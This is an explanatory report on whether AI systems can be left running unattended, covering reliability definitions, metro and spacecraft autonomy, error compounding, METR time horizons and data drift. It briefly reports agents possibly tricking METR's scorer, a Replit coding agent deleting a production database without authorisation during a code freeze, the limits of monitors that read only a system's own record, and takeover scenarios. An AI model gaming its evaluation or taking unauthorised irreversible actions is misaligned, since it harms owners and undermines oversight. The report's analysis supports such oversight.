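# Whether AI systems can be left to run unattended

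## What it means to run unattended, and the argument that AI cannot

Builders, buyers and critics of AI systems disagree over whether such a system can be left to run with nobody watching it, correcting it or repairing what it runs on. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) describes the kind of model that five engineers have to retrain every quarter. One engineer trains it and puts it into service. When its performance slips, an alert fires, and a different engineer finds that the incoming data have shifted, retrains the model and goes back to other work. Kriuk concludes that this "is not an autonomous system with a light maintenance overhead" but a pipeline with some automated parts, and that the automated share shrinks as the surroundings become less stable. He names no company and reports no measurements, so the case is an illustration, but it shows that much of what looks from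 outside like software running on its own may be work done by people out of sight.

In this report, a model is a program that engineers fit to example data, so its behaviour comes from patterns in the examples rather than from hand-written rules. Training is this fitting, and retraining repeats it on newer data. Deployment is putting the model into actual use, where it receives real inputs and its outputs have consequences. An AI agent is a model that takes actions over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a code editor, whereas a simple chatbot only answers one request. Ground truth is information about how things really are that comes from somewhere other than the system's own outputs. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, the ground truth is who went on to repay, which the bank learns by waiting.

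The deployed system also includes more than the model. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) include the data, software, tools, stored memory and human oversight, and point out that failures can arise from how these parts interact. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single component seems to have broken.

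### For how long, where, and without whom

"Unattended" means little until someone has filled in three blanks: for how long, in what operating domain, and without which kind of human attention.

Reliability engineers already insist that a claim of reliability specify a period and an operating domain, meaning the conditions for which the designers built and tested the system. Pan and colleagues define the reliability of an AI system as dependable performance of its intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, backed by evidence. They add that the evidence is no longer valid once the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change.

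An AI system can need three kinds of attention, which are easily confused. Operating attention is watching and steering the system during a run, and occasionally rescuing it. Upkeep is all the work that keeps the system fit for use, including repair, software updates, data correction, retraining and checking. Authorising is deciding what the system is for, and approving or refusing actions that need approval. A system runs unattended in the full sense if it runs for a stated interval while nobody does any of these things.

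The unattended interval is then the longest such stretch over which the risk of uncorrected failure stays below a chosen limit. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that a failure which nobody has corrected has occurred by time $t$, and $\varepsilon$ for the limit. The unattended interval is

$$T^* = \max\{\,t : F(t) \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate, on average once in 1,000 hours. An owner who will accept a 10% risk of failure can leave it alone for about 105 hours, but one who will accept only 1% must return after about ten. We therefore can't answer "can it run unattended?" without knowing how much risk the owner will accept.

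Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, use *automation* for machinery that performs predefined tasks by fixed rules, and *autonomy* for AI systems that perform tasks without human intervention in specific operating contexts. Both words describe how the machine does its task, but not who has to be around. A chess program, for example, picks every move itself but still depends on somebody to keep the computer running.

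"Autonomy" is ambiguous in another way. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, an entity's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. The early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do, because failure would have cost so much that a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues use "over-trust" for the opposite mistake, giving a machine more freedom than its competence supports. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's term *self-sufficient AI* is far more demanding than their "self-sufficiency". It means AI that, together with its physical infrastructure, could maintain itself and grow with no human labour.

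### A thermostat, a metro and a spacecraft

Bradshaw and colleagues' favourite example is the household thermostat, which they credit with an "admirable degree" of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness, at least until it goes out of calibration. It runs for years with nobody operating it. Its domain is small, since it only has to work indoors, and a failure usually means a chilly evening, so the owner can set a generous limit on risk. Someone authorised it to run by once turning the dial to 20 degrees.

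A thermostat cannot detect an error in its own calibration. If its sensor reads two degrees high, it will hold the room two degrees too cold, and every reading it takes will match the setting. A person can notice the fault by feeling cold or by checking another thermometer.

Rail standards grade train operation from 0, where a driver proceeds on sight, to 4, "unattended train operation". UITP, the international public transport association, reports that metros have run unattended for over 40 years and that more than 1,000 km of line do so every day. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), published by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reprints the standard's list of who does what at each grade. At grade 4, technical systems ensure a safe route, control speed and braking, operate the doors, and put trains into service and take them out. The exception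 is handling emergencies, for which the list allows staff in an operational control centre as well as, or instead of, technical systems.

The regulator's detailed guidance still relies on people for many tasks. If obstacle detection stops a train, an authorised and competent person has to decide whether it may move again, and must first record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to go on. Passengers in every carriage must be able to speak to a controller. If unattended running stops for more than 24 hours, the operator has to check that the whole line is clear by sending something other than an ordinary unattended passenger train down it. Staff recover a failed train by driving it from an onboard console, controlling it remotely or sending another train to fetch it. Depots have their own rules for keeping workers apart from trains that move by themselves. The regulator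 also reminds designers that drivers used to do things no one had listed as functions, such as noticing track defects or severe weather, and that something else now has to do them.

On a railway, "unattended" means that the train carries no staff who are needed to run it, though the railway itself may still have staff. An attendant on board is also weak evidence that the train needs one. The Community of Metros' *Research*, presented in 2015, found that some metros whose lines meet the grade 4 specification put attendants on all their trains anyway, for customer service among other reasons. The researchers coined the phrase "Attended GoA4" for these metros.

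Spacecraft are the hardest test, because nobody can go and fix them. The ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard for European space projects, defines on-board autonomy as the capability to manage routine or contingency operations "without ground segment intervention for a given period of time". NASA's New Horizons probe recently demonstrated this over a long period. On 7 August 2025, flight controllers confirmed that it had entered the longest hibernation of its mission. Its fault-protection software had been updated beforehand to help it operate farther from the Sun than its designers had planned for (NASA, 2025). According to *The New Horizons spacecraft has emerged from hibernation after a record period*, an internal timer woke the probe after 321 days, on 23 June 2026, when it was 9.5 billion kilometres away and its radio signals took almost nine hours to reach Earth.

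During hibernation, much of New Horizons has no power. The flight computer monitors the system's health and, according to NASA, broadcasts a status tone once a week. Alice Bowman, the mission operations manager, told NASA that every report was "green". By the strict definition, the craft did not run unattended for 321 days, because people on Earth were listening for the tone. It went unchecked for about a week at a time, some 46 times, and the green reports gave controllers no reason to step in. They could not have done so quickly, because a fault report and the command sent in response would have spent nearly 18 hours in transit.

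Spacecraft engineers handle that delay in a way that applies well outside their field. ECSS requires a safe mode, in which the craft protects itself and stays reachable, to last significantly longer than ground controllers need to react. The engineers have to make sure that a craft that fails can stay in a harmless state until somebody responds, but they do not have to promise that nothing will fail. A metro train can often do much the same by stopping. Many software agents have no obvious equivalent, because stopping halfway through a payment or a database change may itself do damage.

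### The argument in five steps

The case against unattended AI turns up in several literatures, seldom spelled out. In premises it goes like this:

1. Errors occur in any working system, and they accumulate unless something corrects them.
2. The surroundings change, and equipment wears out.
3. Noticing and repairing this takes information from outside the system.
4. Only people can supply that information and carry out the repairs.
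5. So no AI system stays reliable for long without people.

People assert a weak and a strong version of the conclusion. The weak version is that no AI system now in use stays reliable for long without people. It requires the premises about error, change and outside information to be true only of present systems in their present settings, and premise 4 to mean only that no machine at present does all of the remaining work. The strong version is that no AI system anyone could ever build would stay reliable for long without people. It requires error and wear to be inescapable, and premise 4 to be a permanent limit, meaning that people provide something no sensor, robot or second AI could replace. Evidence from current deployments bears directly on the weak version but only slightly on the strong one, however much of it there is.

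Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that an AI system without people eventually fails, which could happen this afternoon or in thirty years. How long a system can run unattended has to be measured, and the answer will be different for a thermostat and a trading agent.

The claim that errors accumulate is also true only of some systems. A model that sorts photographs one at a time and gets two in a hundred wrong will still get two in a hundred wrong next year if the photographs stay alike, because one mistake doesn't affect the next photograph. But an agent that enters a wrong figure in a ledger and then plans next month's purchases from the ledger can get the purchases wrong too. The photographs may not stay alike, however. Premise 2 describes this kind of change, which is called drift in machine learning.

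Premise 3 has the firmest support. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of it. Everything a system can read (its inputs, states, outputs and logs) makes up its internal record. Two runs may leave identical records even if only one has strayed from its goal. A monitor that sees only the record must return the same verdict on both runs, so it gets one wrong, and adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't fix the error. The miscalibrated thermostat is an everyday example.

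But the thermostat also shows how big the step from premise 3 to premise 4 is. The device lacks information from outside itself, and a second thermometer would supply it without a person having to notice the cold. A defender of premise 4 will answer that the second thermometer goes out of calibration too, and that somebody must check it. An opponent will propose a third, or a machine that replaces old sensors. The central question in the dispute is whether that chain has to end in a human being or merely does so at present, and the first three premises don't settle it.

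Premise 4 is trivially true if any human contribution at any time counts, including building the second thermometer. Every machine would then depend on people forever, and the claim would not help an owner decide whether to stay in the building. The definition above avoids this problem because it counts only human attention during a stated interval.

### Who holds the argument, and who rejects its fourth premise

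The oldest and most careful version of the argument that AI cannot run unattended comes from human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods say "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer because no entity, including a human, performs competently in every task and situation. They cite a 2012 US Defense Science Board task force, which told commanders that there are no fully autonomous systems "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers" and that people supervise all machines to some degree.

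This is true, but it is a weaker argument than it seems, because almost everyone who wants to leave a system running needs it to cope only with the situations that will come up while they are away. Bradshaw and colleagues partly concede this when they write that software may perform "gloriously" without supervision inside its competence envelope. Their main concern is the edge of that envelope, where the context shifts and the same software fails badly.

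They also object to ranking whole machines by "level of autonomy", an objection that matters in practice. The Defense Science Board's reason was that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and either a person or a computer may perform each one at a given moment. The rail regulator's table avoids some of this problem by treating each function separately. Anyone who claims that an AI agent runs unattended would do well to specify, in the same way, which functions they mean.

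Critics also argue that automating a task changes people's work and does not simply remove them, because someone now has to set goals, monitor progress and coordinate. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) lists the belief that automation reduces manpower needs as one of its myths. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the law of stretched systems, named by Woods and Erik Hollnagel, under which organisations turn every improvement into more output or a faster pace, so the human workload does not fall. This argument is about what organisations choose, so it explains why people stay around automated systems but does not show that the systems would fail if those people left.

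Bradshaw and colleagues mainly hold the weak version. They wrote in 2013 that full autonomy is "barely possible" and that machines will remain limited in the generality of their inference and adaptation "for the foreseeable future". Their forecast about generality has held up less well than their point about supervision. Machines now do a much larger share of the work, but people still authorise it. Li and colleagues cite Google's report that AI now generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve.

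David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, goes further. His book *Our Robots, Ourselves* draws on spaceflight, deep-sea vehicles, aviation and drones. He told IEEE Spectrum in *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century* (2015) that human judgment and experience had tempered the autonomy in every one of the book's 30 to 40 examples. Hathaway's review, also titled *Our Robots, Ourselves*, quotes him calling it a myth that robots can operate entirely on their own "today or in the future", which is the strong version of the argument. His evidence is a historical tendency. He told MIT News that full autonomy may be a useful idea to guide research, but that systems do not move toward it once they reach the real world.

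A tendency across several dozen cases is meaningful evidence, but it falls well short of justifying the words "in the future". The cases also lean towards costly and dangerous machines, whose owners have strong reasons to keep a person nearby even if the machine doesn't need one. The metro attendants show that a person's presence doesn't prove the machine needs them. The Defense Science Board report that Mindell cites in the interview doesn't add independent support, since it makes the same comparison with soldiers that Bradshaw and colleagues quote. Mindell did allow exceptions for well-controlled places that change little, such as college campuses and Disney World, because full autonomy assumes that engineers have completely understood the task and the environment before the trip begins.

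The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues more bluntly, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, that most successful AI deployments have a human somewhere in the loop. Sometimes it is the user, who skips the bad search results or lifts the stuck robot vacuum cleaner by its handle. Sometimes it is staff whom the company would rather not mention. He cites shops without checkouts where, by his account, remote workers spent an hour or more per customer replaying video to see what had gone into the basket. He also cites driverless taxis in San Francisco, which already operated beyond the campuses Mindell described but still had remote helpers.

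Brooks adds that this is likely to last, because open environments such as roads produce a long tail of rare events that take decades to discover and fix. He calls the fixes "AI-complete", meaning that they would require a more powerful AI than they would produce. Chess programs avoided this problem because a chessboard is a closed world. His remedy is to limit the area in which a system operates, and he does not object to leaving it unattended if that area is small enough.

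Others use the argument to dispute AI takeover scenarios, saying that an AI that got rid of people would lose those who keep its power and hardware running. They need the strong version of the argument, or at least one that applies well beyond today's systems.

Kriuk accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one. Present systems, he says, would not survive without the people who keep re-specifying them, but the labour that a truly adaptive system would require is, in the limit, none. He measures progress towards that limit with an "adaptivity index",

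$$\alpha = \left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right)\rho,$$

where $h$ is the number of settings that people must choose for each new task, $h_{\max}$ the number for a fully hand-tuned rival, and $\rho$ the system's performance as a fraction of the rival's. A system that needs 5 settings where the rival needs 50, and performs 95% as well, scores 0.855. Kriuk says himself that no system with zero such settings exists today, and he offers a research programme without experiments. The index also counts one narrow kind of attention. A system could score a perfect 1 while technicians replaced its failed disks every week and clerks supplied the correct answers for its retraining. Driving $h$ to zero would remove the tuning and leave most of premise 4 standing.

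Li and colleagues partly reject the premise. They hold that sensors, verification programs and set procedures can supply the missing outside information, so machines can take over routine checking once people have validated the method. They reserve authorising, which means setting and revising the goal, for people, and call this role "ineliminable" for AI systems that serve human purposes. This is hard to dispute, partly because a system that serves people's purposes has to get those purposes from people. But it doesn't establish whether such a system would keep functioning without people, and it doesn't apply to an AI system that no longer served anybody's purposes. The claim therefore doesn't help rule out a takeover scenario, where the question is who would repair infrastructure such as power lines.

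## How long an AI system can run before an error needs outside correction

Hardly anyone disputes the first half of premise 1, that errors occur. The rate at which uncorrected errors accumulate can be partly calculated, and it is higher than most people would expect.

Suppose an agent has to reconcile a company's accounts in 100 steps, each building on the ones before. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish without a mistake about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step the figure is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%.

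If each step is right with probability at least $p$, given that all the earlier steps were right, then all $n$ steps are right with probability at least $p^n$. This is because the chance that the first two steps are both right is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, and so on for later steps. The steps don't have to be independent, as Li and colleagues point out. But $p$ does have to hold after every correct history the agent might meet, which is hard to establish from a few test runs.

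### How far apart the checks can be

An owner can turn this rule into a timetable for checking. Let $\tau$ be the probability the owner wants that a stretch of $L$ steps contains no error. Then $p^L$ must be at least $\tau$. Taking logarithms gives $L \ln p \ge \ln \tau$, and because $\ln p$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. The longest stretch that meets the target is

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor,$$

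where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Li and colleagues use this formula to space checkpoints. It gives a cautious estimate of the unattended interval, in steps rather than hours, with $\tau$ equal to one minus the accepted risk.

| Chance that a step is right ($p$) | Target for the stretch ($\tau$) | Steps between checks ($L^*$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2 |
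| 0.99 | 0.5 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 105 |

Cutting an agent's error rate to a tenth lets it run about ten times as long before an error needs outside correction. Requiring a 90% success rate instead of 50% cancels most of that gain.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. Li and colleagues let a step be a whole cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again, so mistakes the agent fixes within the cycle don't lower $p$. They accept that engineers can only validate $p$ separately in each deployment.

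Regular checks slow the accumulation of errors but don't stop it, because checks don't always repair the errors present. In the worked example by Li and colleagues, an agent with $p = 0.95$ does a 100-step task with a check at least every 13 steps, and each check repairs an existing error 99% of the time. The risk that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error uncorrected is then at most 3.8%. For 200 steps, the same formula gives about 7.5%.

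The figure for a single check at the end of the 100 steps is lower, at just under 1%, but Li and colleagues warn that the two figures can't be used to rank the timetables because they are upper bounds on different events. The single check also works only if an error on step 4 can still be repaired after step 100.

### What METR's hours measure

The best-known data on how real agents fail as tasks get longer come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It scores whole tasks rather than steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an agent completes in 50% of attempts.

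METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, or estimates the length if it has no reliable time. An agent then attempts each task six times. Scoring is mostly automatic, but staff review runs in which the agent may have tricked the scorer. Finally, METR fits a curve of the agent's success against the logarithm of human time and reads off the task length at which success is 50% or 80%.

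According to METR, a 16-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

The horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

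Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR has more often had to estimate how long people would need for those. The best agents also now pass nearly every task, so the task length at which they would fail half the time is near or beyond that of the longest tasks in the suite. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for that length is 5.3 to 66 hours.

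The human times add further uncertainty. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of his analysis, so the speed of improvement is more certain than any single horizon. Human time also tracks difficulty for AI unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

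METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent working alone has to judge whether its work is good enough, so weak judgment matters more for unattended operation than one would infer from the coding scores.

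### Half-lives, and the trouble with 99%

Half the time is a very low standard for leaving anything alone. Getting from there to 80% or 99% takes a theory of how success falls off with length, and the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, however far it has already got. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the half-life:

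$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $T_q$ is the length at which that chance is $q$. This is the checkpoint formula with very small steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

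In this model, the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. A 50% horizon of 16 hours means a horizon of about 5.2 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. These horizons measure how long the work would take a person, so an agent five times as fast would finish the 14 minutes of work in less than three.

The measured 80% horizons don't quite match the half-life model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours on METR's 80% chart. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, the model overstates its 80% horizon by more than an hour, and by more if the true 50% horizon is longer. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is too unsteady to conclude from this that agents fail more in the early part of a task than in the later part. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord used a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon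 of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is below the model's prediction. METR has since corrected a mistake in its fitting, and Li and colleagues give the new values as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36, which is above the prediction.

For any plausible ratio, the gap shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long a system can run reliably. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

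So the 99% figure depends on which curve one assumes. Applied to an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50%, three candidates give:

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (Ord's half-life) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Log-logistic, the type METR fits, with slope 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, with shape 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

The Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$, with scale $s$ and shape $k$, allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate falls over time when $k$ is below 1. In February 2026, a new analysis of METR's data with this curve changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports shapes of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and concludes that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He also calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", because the data hardly favour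 one curve over another that gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long.

His first conclusion may have been premature. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and its failure rate never changes within a task. Then 27% of all attempts fail in the first hour, but only about 4.5% of those that survive eight hours fail in the ninth. The overall failure rate drops sixfold only because nearly all attempts at the harder tasks have already failed. Ord had raised this possibility himself in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

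Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that no log-logistic or Weibull horizon curve, however well measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the rate is constant within a task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the rate may be rising.

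Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model for which it showed a falling failure rate. It pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models in the older release. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR got the human times, and the evidence for a rising rate disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, above all that the first hour of a long task resembles a one-hour task. Nobody yet knows whether a current agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it goes on, so an owner has no firm basis for assuming that a good first hour makes the second one safer.

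### After the first mistake

The $p^n$ rule covers only runs with no errors. What an agent does after its first error matters just as much if nobody steps in.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, mainly tested whether models could keep carrying out a plan. According to Li and colleagues, the experiments gave the models both the plan and the knowledge that the task required. In models that answer directly, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps. This effect depended on the type of model. Models in a "thinking" mode, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did better, and the accuracy of one of them, Qwen3, was still relatively stable at turn 100. The experiments did not test planning, which can also go wrong in a long project.

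The main objection to the compounding argument is that agents fix many of their own mistakes. A programmer who makes twenty errors in a day and corrects them all by evening ends up with a working program, even though the $p^n$ rule would count the day as a failure. Li and colleagues present $p^n$ as a lower bound for this reason. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. In transcripts of failed runs, they saw that the older GPT-4 tended to repeat an action that hadn't worked, while a newer model tried something else. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

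METR's time horizons already include self-correction, because an agent that makes a mistake and then fixes it still passes the task. Adding extra time for self-correction to a measured horizon therefore counts it twice.

Retrying is another remedy. If an attempt succeeds half the time, seven independent attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time. With a dependable test to pick out the success, the agent can raise its success rate from 50% to 99% by using more computing. This is a serious objection to the pessimistic figures in the 99% column above, and where retrying works, the half-life of a single attempt hardly matters.

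Repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Allowing seven attempts at each task like these would bring the success rate to roughly two-thirds, and allowing seventy would add very little. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so having copies of an agent check each other doesn't help much either.

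An owner who knew beforehand which tasks belong to the reliable third could leave the agent alone with those for much longer than its average suggests. But six test runs aren't enough to tell, because an agent that succeeds only 61% of the time will still pass all six about one time in twenty.

### Cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR says they are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. It also says that agents do worse on messier tasks.

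Naam estimates how long a task AI can complete with 80% success, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own figure because he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate these lengths 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

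Part of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. The rest of the gap is harder to dismiss. If the half-life model also held for these tasks, a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate would shrink to less than a minute at 99%.

Yet both companies use these agents heavily. They can do so because bad code usually does little harm if somebody catches it before it goes into service.

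### When the error can't be undone

An average success rate counts a misspelt heading and a deleted database equally as failures, but the two have very different implications for how long an AI system can be left unattended.

Suppose an agent drafts documents and makes an error in one step out of a hundred, but only one error in a thousand does irreparable damage. The chance of irreparable damage is then one in 100,000 per step. An owner who accepts a 1% risk of such damage can leave the agent alone for 1,005 steps, during which it will make about ten repairable errors. Now suppose a second agent sends payments and makes an error in only one step out of 10,000, but the money can never be recovered. For the same 1% risk, its owner has to check it after 100 steps, ten times as often as the first agent, even though it makes errors a hundredth as often.

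The acceptable risk between checks is at most $B/C$, where $B$ is the expected loss the owner can bear over that period and $C$ is the loss from one irreversible error. If $B$ is £100 and $C$ is £1,000, the risk can be up to 10%, and the payments agent can run for about 1,050 steps. If $C$ is £1 million, the limit falls to 0.01%, and the same agent can take only one step.

Evenly spaced checks are a poor defence against irreversible errors, because the damaging step may come just after a check. Li and colleagues also recommend checking before every serious irreversible action, with automatic safeguards where events move too fast for people. They cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database without authorisation during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. A review at the end of that day would have found the deletion too late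 to prevent it.

If a person has to approve each irreversible action, an agent can't run unattended for longer than the gap between two such actions, however good it is. The owner can lengthen this interval by taking permissions away. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account", with controls that the agent can't waive. An agent that can only move files to a holding folder can run for longer than the same agent with permission to delete them. If a company upgrades to a better model and gives it access to the bank account, the safe interval may get shorter even though the error rate falls.

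Many actions are reversible only for a while. If a firm keeps its backups for seven days, the owner can restore a wrongly deleted file in a few minutes until the backup expires, after which the file is lost permanently. The owner therefore has to return early enough to notice that the file is missing and restore it within the seven days.

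## How the world moves away from a trained model

The last section treated an agent's chance of getting a step right as fixed. But that chance is estimated from particular tasks at a particular time, and it can fall later even if the agent doesn't change. According to Premise 2, it will fall, because engineers fit a model to past data and the model's surroundings keep changing.

### Three kinds of drift

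Let $x$ be what a model receives and $y$ the right answer. Training gives the model an estimate of $P(y \mid x)$, the chance of each answer given the input. Drift can change any of three things.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, an app that names garden birds, trained on summer photographs, starts to receive dim, snowy ones in December. The correct label for a robin is still "robin", but the app's training data included few pictures like these.

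In label shift, $P(y)$, or how common each label is, changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, flu causes the same cough in January as in July, but many more people have it in January.

In concept drift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. For example, a landlord can reuse a five-year-old advertisement for a flat word for word but ask a much higher rent.

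A deployed model receives its inputs straight away, but the right answers often come late or never. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies and industry articles, notes that engineers therefore use shifts in the inputs and in the model's outputs as stand-ins for accuracy. This works for the bird app, whose December photographs are measurably darker, but not for the flats. If every rent rises by 30% and the advertisements stay the same, the model's estimates stay the same too, so there is no shift to detect.

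Label shift is only partly visible in a model's inputs. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a cough, as do 20% of other patients. When flu spreads from 5% of patients to 30%, the share who cough rises from 23% to 38%, which a clinic can easily count. The chance that a coughing patient has flu rises from 17% to 63%. But a bad hay fever season could also raise the share who cough to 38% while flu stays at 5%, and then only about 11% of coughing patients would have flu. The clinic can see that something has changed, but it can't tell from the coughs alone whether its model should now predict more flu or less.

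### How fast a frozen estimate goes wrong

Suppose a quantity $X$ moves each day by a random step with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of earlier steps. Somebody measures it exactly on day 0 and then leaves that figure in place. The variances of independent steps add up, so after $t$ days the expected squared error is

$$E\left[(X_t - X_0)^2\right] = t.$$

Without checks, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 10 after 100 days and about 19 after a year. An exact check every $k$ days resets the error to zero, so the expected squared error never exceeds $k$. With weekly checks, the typical error never exceeds about 2.6, however long the system runs. If each check gives the value from $d$ days earlier, the limit on the expected squared error becomes $k + d$.

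An owner who can tolerate a typical error of 5 can therefore leave the estimate alone for 25 days, and one who can tolerate 10 can leave it for 100.

Other kinds of change give different results. If the quantity climbs by one unit every day, a frozen estimate is off by 100 after 100 days, not 10. If the quantity instead keeps returning to an average, retaining 90% of its distance from that average each day and then taking a random step of variance 1, the expected squared error of an estimate frozen at the average never exceeds 5.3. That limit is lower than the one weekly checks guarantee for the wandering quantity, and it requires no checks. All three quantities change every day, so premise 2 is true of all of them, but a frozen estimate fails for only two.

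### What happened to models that nobody updated

The broadest test on real data is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). Vela, Sharp and colleagues paired each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices with four standard types of model: a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date and tested it at a random later date. They chose only datasets without abrupt changes, and only pairings that predicted well at first. Accuracy fell as the models aged in 91% of the 128 pairings.

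The count of pairings doesn't measure how far or how fast accuracy fell. Some of the hospital and weather models hardly changed for several years. On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the linear regression remained accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data can't by itself explain the failures. Some of the failures probably happened because a random forest averages its training examples, so it can't predict a share price higher than any it was trained on, whereas a linear regression can follow the price upward.

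Some errors also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even for flight delays and hospital waits, whose data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. An owner who tested such a model only on the anniversary of its training might find it accurate every time and miss its larger errors in between.

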